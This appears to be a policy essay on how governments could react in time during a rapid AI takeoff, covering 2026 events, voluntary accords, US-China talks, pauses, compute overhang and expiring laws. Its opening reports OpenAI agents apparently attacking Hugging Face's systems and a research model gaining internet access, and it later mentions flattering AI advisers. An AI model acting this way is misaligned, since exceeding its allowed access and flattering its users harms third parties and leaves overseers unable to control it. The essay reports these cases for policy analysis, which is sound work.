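On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems, and OpenAI soon found that its AI agents had probably carried it out. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

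OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That delay was twice as long as the pause itself. The day before the announcement, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

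In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine leading AI models before release. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If AI capability doubles every four months, it will double by the time the report is due.

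The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI. The deadline for the first meeting is November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two countries planned a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and expected to compare methods of testing models before release.

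Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. President Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024, so the two countries took two years to extend it to military decisions more broadly.

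Of the 2026 responses, this one bears most directly on the window for an AI-enforced constitution, but its effect depends on what "involved" means. If an officer has to approve every attack, soldiers keep some power to refuse. If a general only has to approve a plan once and AI does the rest, the army could automate almost completely without breaking the agreement.

### Which responses are binding

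Under the White House accord, each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though it could later become law. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and political pressure, but not a fine. By contrast, the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and California can fine a developer up to $1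 million per violation.

The responses that took weeks were not binding, while the binding ones took a year or more. In a six-month window, a government with no relevant law in place would probably have only voluntary promises to rely on. A law already in force can work much faster. SB 53 took California a year to pass, but it gives developers only 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state.

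Company pauses give outsiders little extra time. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, about a tenth of a doubling at four months per doubling, and other companies kept training during it. That was enough time for OpenAI to repair its security, which was the purpose of the pause, but far too little for a legislature to decide anything.

Advice can also take years to have an effect. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson urged AI companies to have external oversight in place by the time AI began to accelerate its own development. Three years later, when AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, six companies signed a joint promise to use outside evaluators.

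### What AI advice could speed up

AI could help governments most with work that consists of reading, calculating and writing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests AI advisers could forecast the effects of a policy, check claims during a debate and help design new institutions. AI might also help governments notice changes sooner. Nagar and Eaves say the technical information that reaches many governments is months or even years out of date, and suggest that governments set up laboratories of their own or offices near AI companies.

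The time this saves depends on how much of the process AI can do. Suppose an 18-month process has the five stages below, and AI makes the first two ten times as fast.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | 3 months | 0.3 months |
| Analysing it and drafting a rule | 6 months | 0.6 months |
| Bargaining | 5 months | 5 months |
| Votes and notice periods | 2 months | 2 months |
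| Training staff and starting enforcement | 2 months | 2 months |
| Total | 18 months | 9.9 months |

A 24-month window would then have room for 2.4 rounds of decision-making instead of 1.3, so the government could correct its first attempt. A six-month window would still be too short, because even if AI finished the first two stages instantly, the other three would take nine months.

AI might speed up bargaining too. Negotiators often hide what they would accept because revealing it weakens their position, so they sometimes miss a deal that both sides would prefer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest giving this information to AI delegates, which would negotiate with each other, report only the deal and delete everything else. If this halved the bargaining stage, the total would fall to 7.4 months. But each government would first have to trust the other's delegate, or agree with the other on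 who should build a shared one.

Governments may also fail to use the help they have. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the most powerful public models. They recommend changing procurement rules, arranging confidentiality agreements with AI companies and training staff before the need is urgent. If a window lasted six months, preparation that brought officials good advice three months sooner would add half the window to the time they could use it.

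Quick advice isn't always good. Politicians could already consult impartial experts more often, but many prefer advisers who are loyal or share their ideology. An AI that flatters its user would help such a politician reach the wrong decision faster. The standards companies set now for how AI gives advice could therefore affect decisions during a takeoff.

### What AI advice can't shorten

Better advice doesn't shorten terms of office. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump, in a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, said he opposed any global regulation that would restrain AI. He could change his mind, but unless he leaves office early, the United States won't have a new president until January 2029, 26 months after the speech. At four months per doubling, that is 6.5 doublings, slightly more than a whole window.

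Officials also need time to learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people still in charge after superintelligence arrives to rely partly on the knowledge and beliefs they already have. Someone who has never thought about the rights of digital minds might need months to take in the arguments, even with an excellent tutor.

Governments are also slow to trust each other. American, British and Soviet diplomats began talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958, and in July 1963 they finished a treaty in ten days. For most of the years between, the two sides disagreed about how many inspections each would allow on its territory. The final treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. A better way to tell a distant underground explosion from an earthquake might have saved the diplomats years, while AI that drafted treaty language in seconds would have saved them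 very little time.

AI is therefore more useful to negotiators if it can check whether the other side is keeping its word. But a government has to give the other side's monitoring system access to something valuable, such as its data centres, which also takes trust.

### Calls for an extra year or two

Slowing AI became a prominent public demand in 2026. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" argued for it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "an extra year or two".

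An extra year would matter most in a fast takeoff. Suppose the whole year falls inside a six-doubling window and the government needs 18 months for each round.

| Doubling time | Rounds with no delay | Rounds with one extra year | Rounds with two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 1 month | 0.33 | 1 | 1.7 |

One extra year is just enough for a government to make its first decision in time if doubling is monthly, but too short for another round of decisions if doubling is yearly. A delay before the window opens helps only if people use it to prepare.

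Trump has been the most powerful opponent of slowing down. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted America to keep its lead in AI. In Shenzhen he argued that restraint could destroy the technology's enormous potential, though he accepted that some of its effects were bad and had to be managed carefully.

The argument about leadership applies mainly to a country that slows down alone. If the United States and China slowed equally, the United States would keep its lead. Trump's opposition to global regulation rules out the kind of agreement that could make this possible. The economic argument applies even if everyone slows down, since more people die when a medical treatment is delayed by a year. Whether the delay is worth those deaths depends on how much better people's decisions would be with another year.

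### Using a lead to slow down

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to slow an intelligence explosion. In one, the country in front builds a large lead and then uses it up by going more slowly through the most dangerous period. *Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill (2025), lists ways for the United States to build such a lead, including investment, better protection against theft, visas for Chinese AI researchers and controls on chip exports.

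The country's lead limits how much time it can gain by slowing down. Suppose it is six months ahead of a rival that does its own research. If it stops completely, the rival catches up after six months. If it goes at half speed, the rival catches up after 12 months, but by then the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in six months at full speed. The leader gains six months either way. To gain Amodei's extra year or two, it would need a lead of a year or two. A rival that mostly copies the leader would slow down too, so the lead would last longer.

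With capability estimates as rough as they are, a government could also overestimate its lead and lose it without noticing.

MacAskill suggests that a leader could slow down by not pooling companies' chips once an intelligence explosion has begun, because pooling them would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, the President merges rival projects into one.

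A leader could also require human decisions at important points. In his 2023 talk, Davidson said that human approval on questions of ethics, safety or law could hold back progress even if AI researchers were thinking 100 times as fast as people, and he hoped it would. If a three-month human review had to follow every doubling, a six-doubling window would last at least 18 months, no matter how fast the AI worked between reviews. If each doubling also took one month of research, the window would last two years. The rule would be hard to keep, though, because each review would delay more progress as AI became faster.

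Measures that build a lead can also damage relations with the rival. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States announced new restrictions on chip technology, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

MacAskill thinks China might agree to let the United States go first if the United States promised to share the benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty. Each side could check the other by tracking computing power or AI researchers. He calls this "a hard ask", and export controls probably make it harder.

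### Slowing down by agreement

Countries could also slow down together through regulation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests rules that would be sensible anyway, such as compulsory safety tests before release. If AI systems might have interests, giving them some rights would also slow development. MacAskill's example is requiring companies to pay AI systems for their work. Such rules would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they would just put the countries that adopted them at a disadvantage.

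Agreements to slow AI are hardest to keep when AI would otherwise progress fastest, because a government may be more tempted to cheat if it can get further ahead before anyone notices. Suppose cheating goes undetected for three months. If unrestrained AI would double in capability every 12 months, the cheating government's AI becomes about 1.2 times as capable in that time. If it would double every month, the government's AI becomes eight times as capable.

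MacAskill gives some reasons for optimism. Modern spying makes it hard to hide a large AI project for long, so a country that cheated on an agreement would soon face retaliation. An economy that doubled every six months could also threaten the power of the leaders who allowed it, and they have little reason to risk a new world order. Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI is at least consistent with this, though it has so far required very little of either leader.

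Limits on physical things would be easier to enforce than limits on software. Power stations and chip factories are visible from satellites and take years to build. MacAskill suggests that one country could start by promising to limit how much new power generation it builds each year, and keeping to it. A second country could then do the same before either signs a treaty.

### Stored-up computing power and an earlier start

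Critics of pauses warn that a compute overhang would build up while training stopped, so developers could make up for lost time afterwards.

Suppose capability doubles every four months, and half the progress comes from more computing power and half from better software, which is close to Davidson's guess for the years before his talk. A one-year pause then stops three doublings. If chip production continues, developers have enough extra computing power for 1.5 doublings when training resumes. They quickly make up six months of progress, so the pause delays AI by only six months. To outsiders, this catch-up also looks like a sudden jump.

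So the objection removes half the benefit in this example. During the pause, people still have a full year in which AI doesn't improve. A pause that also stopped growth in computing power would keep the whole delay, which is another reason to prefer limits on chips to limits on training alone.

The last way MacAskill and Moorhouse give to slow an intelligence explosion is to start it earlier. If developers found better algorithms now, fewer would be left to find when AI takes over the research, and the software loop would run out of computing power sooner. That would lower the peak rate of progress.

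Suppose AI goes through 12 doublings over the next six years, divided into two windows of six doublings each. With an early start, each doubling takes six months, so each window lasts three years. With a late start, the first six doublings take nine months each and the last six take three months each, so the first window lasts four and a half years and the second only 18 months. Both paths end on the same day, but the early start doubles the length of the second window and shortens the first by a third.

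An early start is therefore better if the most important decisions come late, as the division of space probably would, and worse if they come early or if governments need those first years to prepare. It is also risky, because faster progress now is certain to use up time, while the calmer period later is only a prediction. Better algorithms might attract more investment in chips, which would raise the peak again.

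### When the body that enforces a pause stays in power

A long pause needs an agency to enforce it. That agency would have to inspect data centres, punish companies and perhaps control the most capable AI. It might then use those powers to stay in charge.

Suppose a pause lowers the chance of a bad lock-in from 30% to 20%, but the agency might separately make itself permanent, which would also be a bad lock-in. The pause is then worthwhile only if the chance of that is below 12.5%. At 12.5%, the chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.875, or 70%, the same as without the pause.

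MacAskill accepts that plans led by one country or project carry a strong risk of creating a single extremely powerful body. He prefers versions that keep power divided, such as a leading country with several competing AI companies and strong protections against a takeover, a coalition of democracies, or a global project. But a body with many members reacts more slowly, so dividing power to guard against a takeover loses some of the time the pause gains.

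### Commitments that expire

Another protection is to give the agency's powers an end date. MacAskill recommends that every major new law or institution lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people vote to renew it. He thinks this is most useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems, the use of space and the governance of an international AI project.

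In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years. He had calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then, and he believed the dead had no right to govern the living. MacAskill notes that the argument would fail if people stopped dying, though he suspects even immortal people should treat their distant future selves as a separate generation.

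Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began in 1964 with interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later and took another four. Other countries were more willing to join an American-led project because they knew they could renegotiate the terms. Temporary terms can therefore shorten reaction time, since governments will accept a five-year rule much sooner than a permanent one.

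Legislators will find it hard to choose how long a law should last if they don't know how fast technology will progress. If technology moves ten times as fast as it did in the past, a 20-year law will be in force through two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. Its review would come sooner if AI progressed faster. But if the computation took only six months, a legislature that needed 18 months to write a replacement would miss the deadline by a year.

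The default after a missed deadline then matters a great deal. If a ban on fully automated armies expired unless legislators renewed it, anyone who wanted such an army would only have to delay the vote. If the ban stayed in force until legislators replaced it, delay would favour its supporters, and the ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Two nuclear treaties had end dates, which left their future open for a time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, and its limits ended when it expired in February 2026.

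MacAskill acknowledges that rival groups could spend huge amounts of money and effort trying to gain influence just before each renewal. A ruler approaching lock-in escape velocity would have an especially strong reason to do so. With 20 years in power and a loyal automated army, the ruler could win the renewal vote or ignore it.

AI enforcement might help here. A system that could uphold a constitution forever could also stop enforcing it on a fixed date unless voters renewed it, and could refuse orders from a ruler who tried to cancel the vote. People would have to build in the end date and decide who counts as a voter before the system took control of the army.
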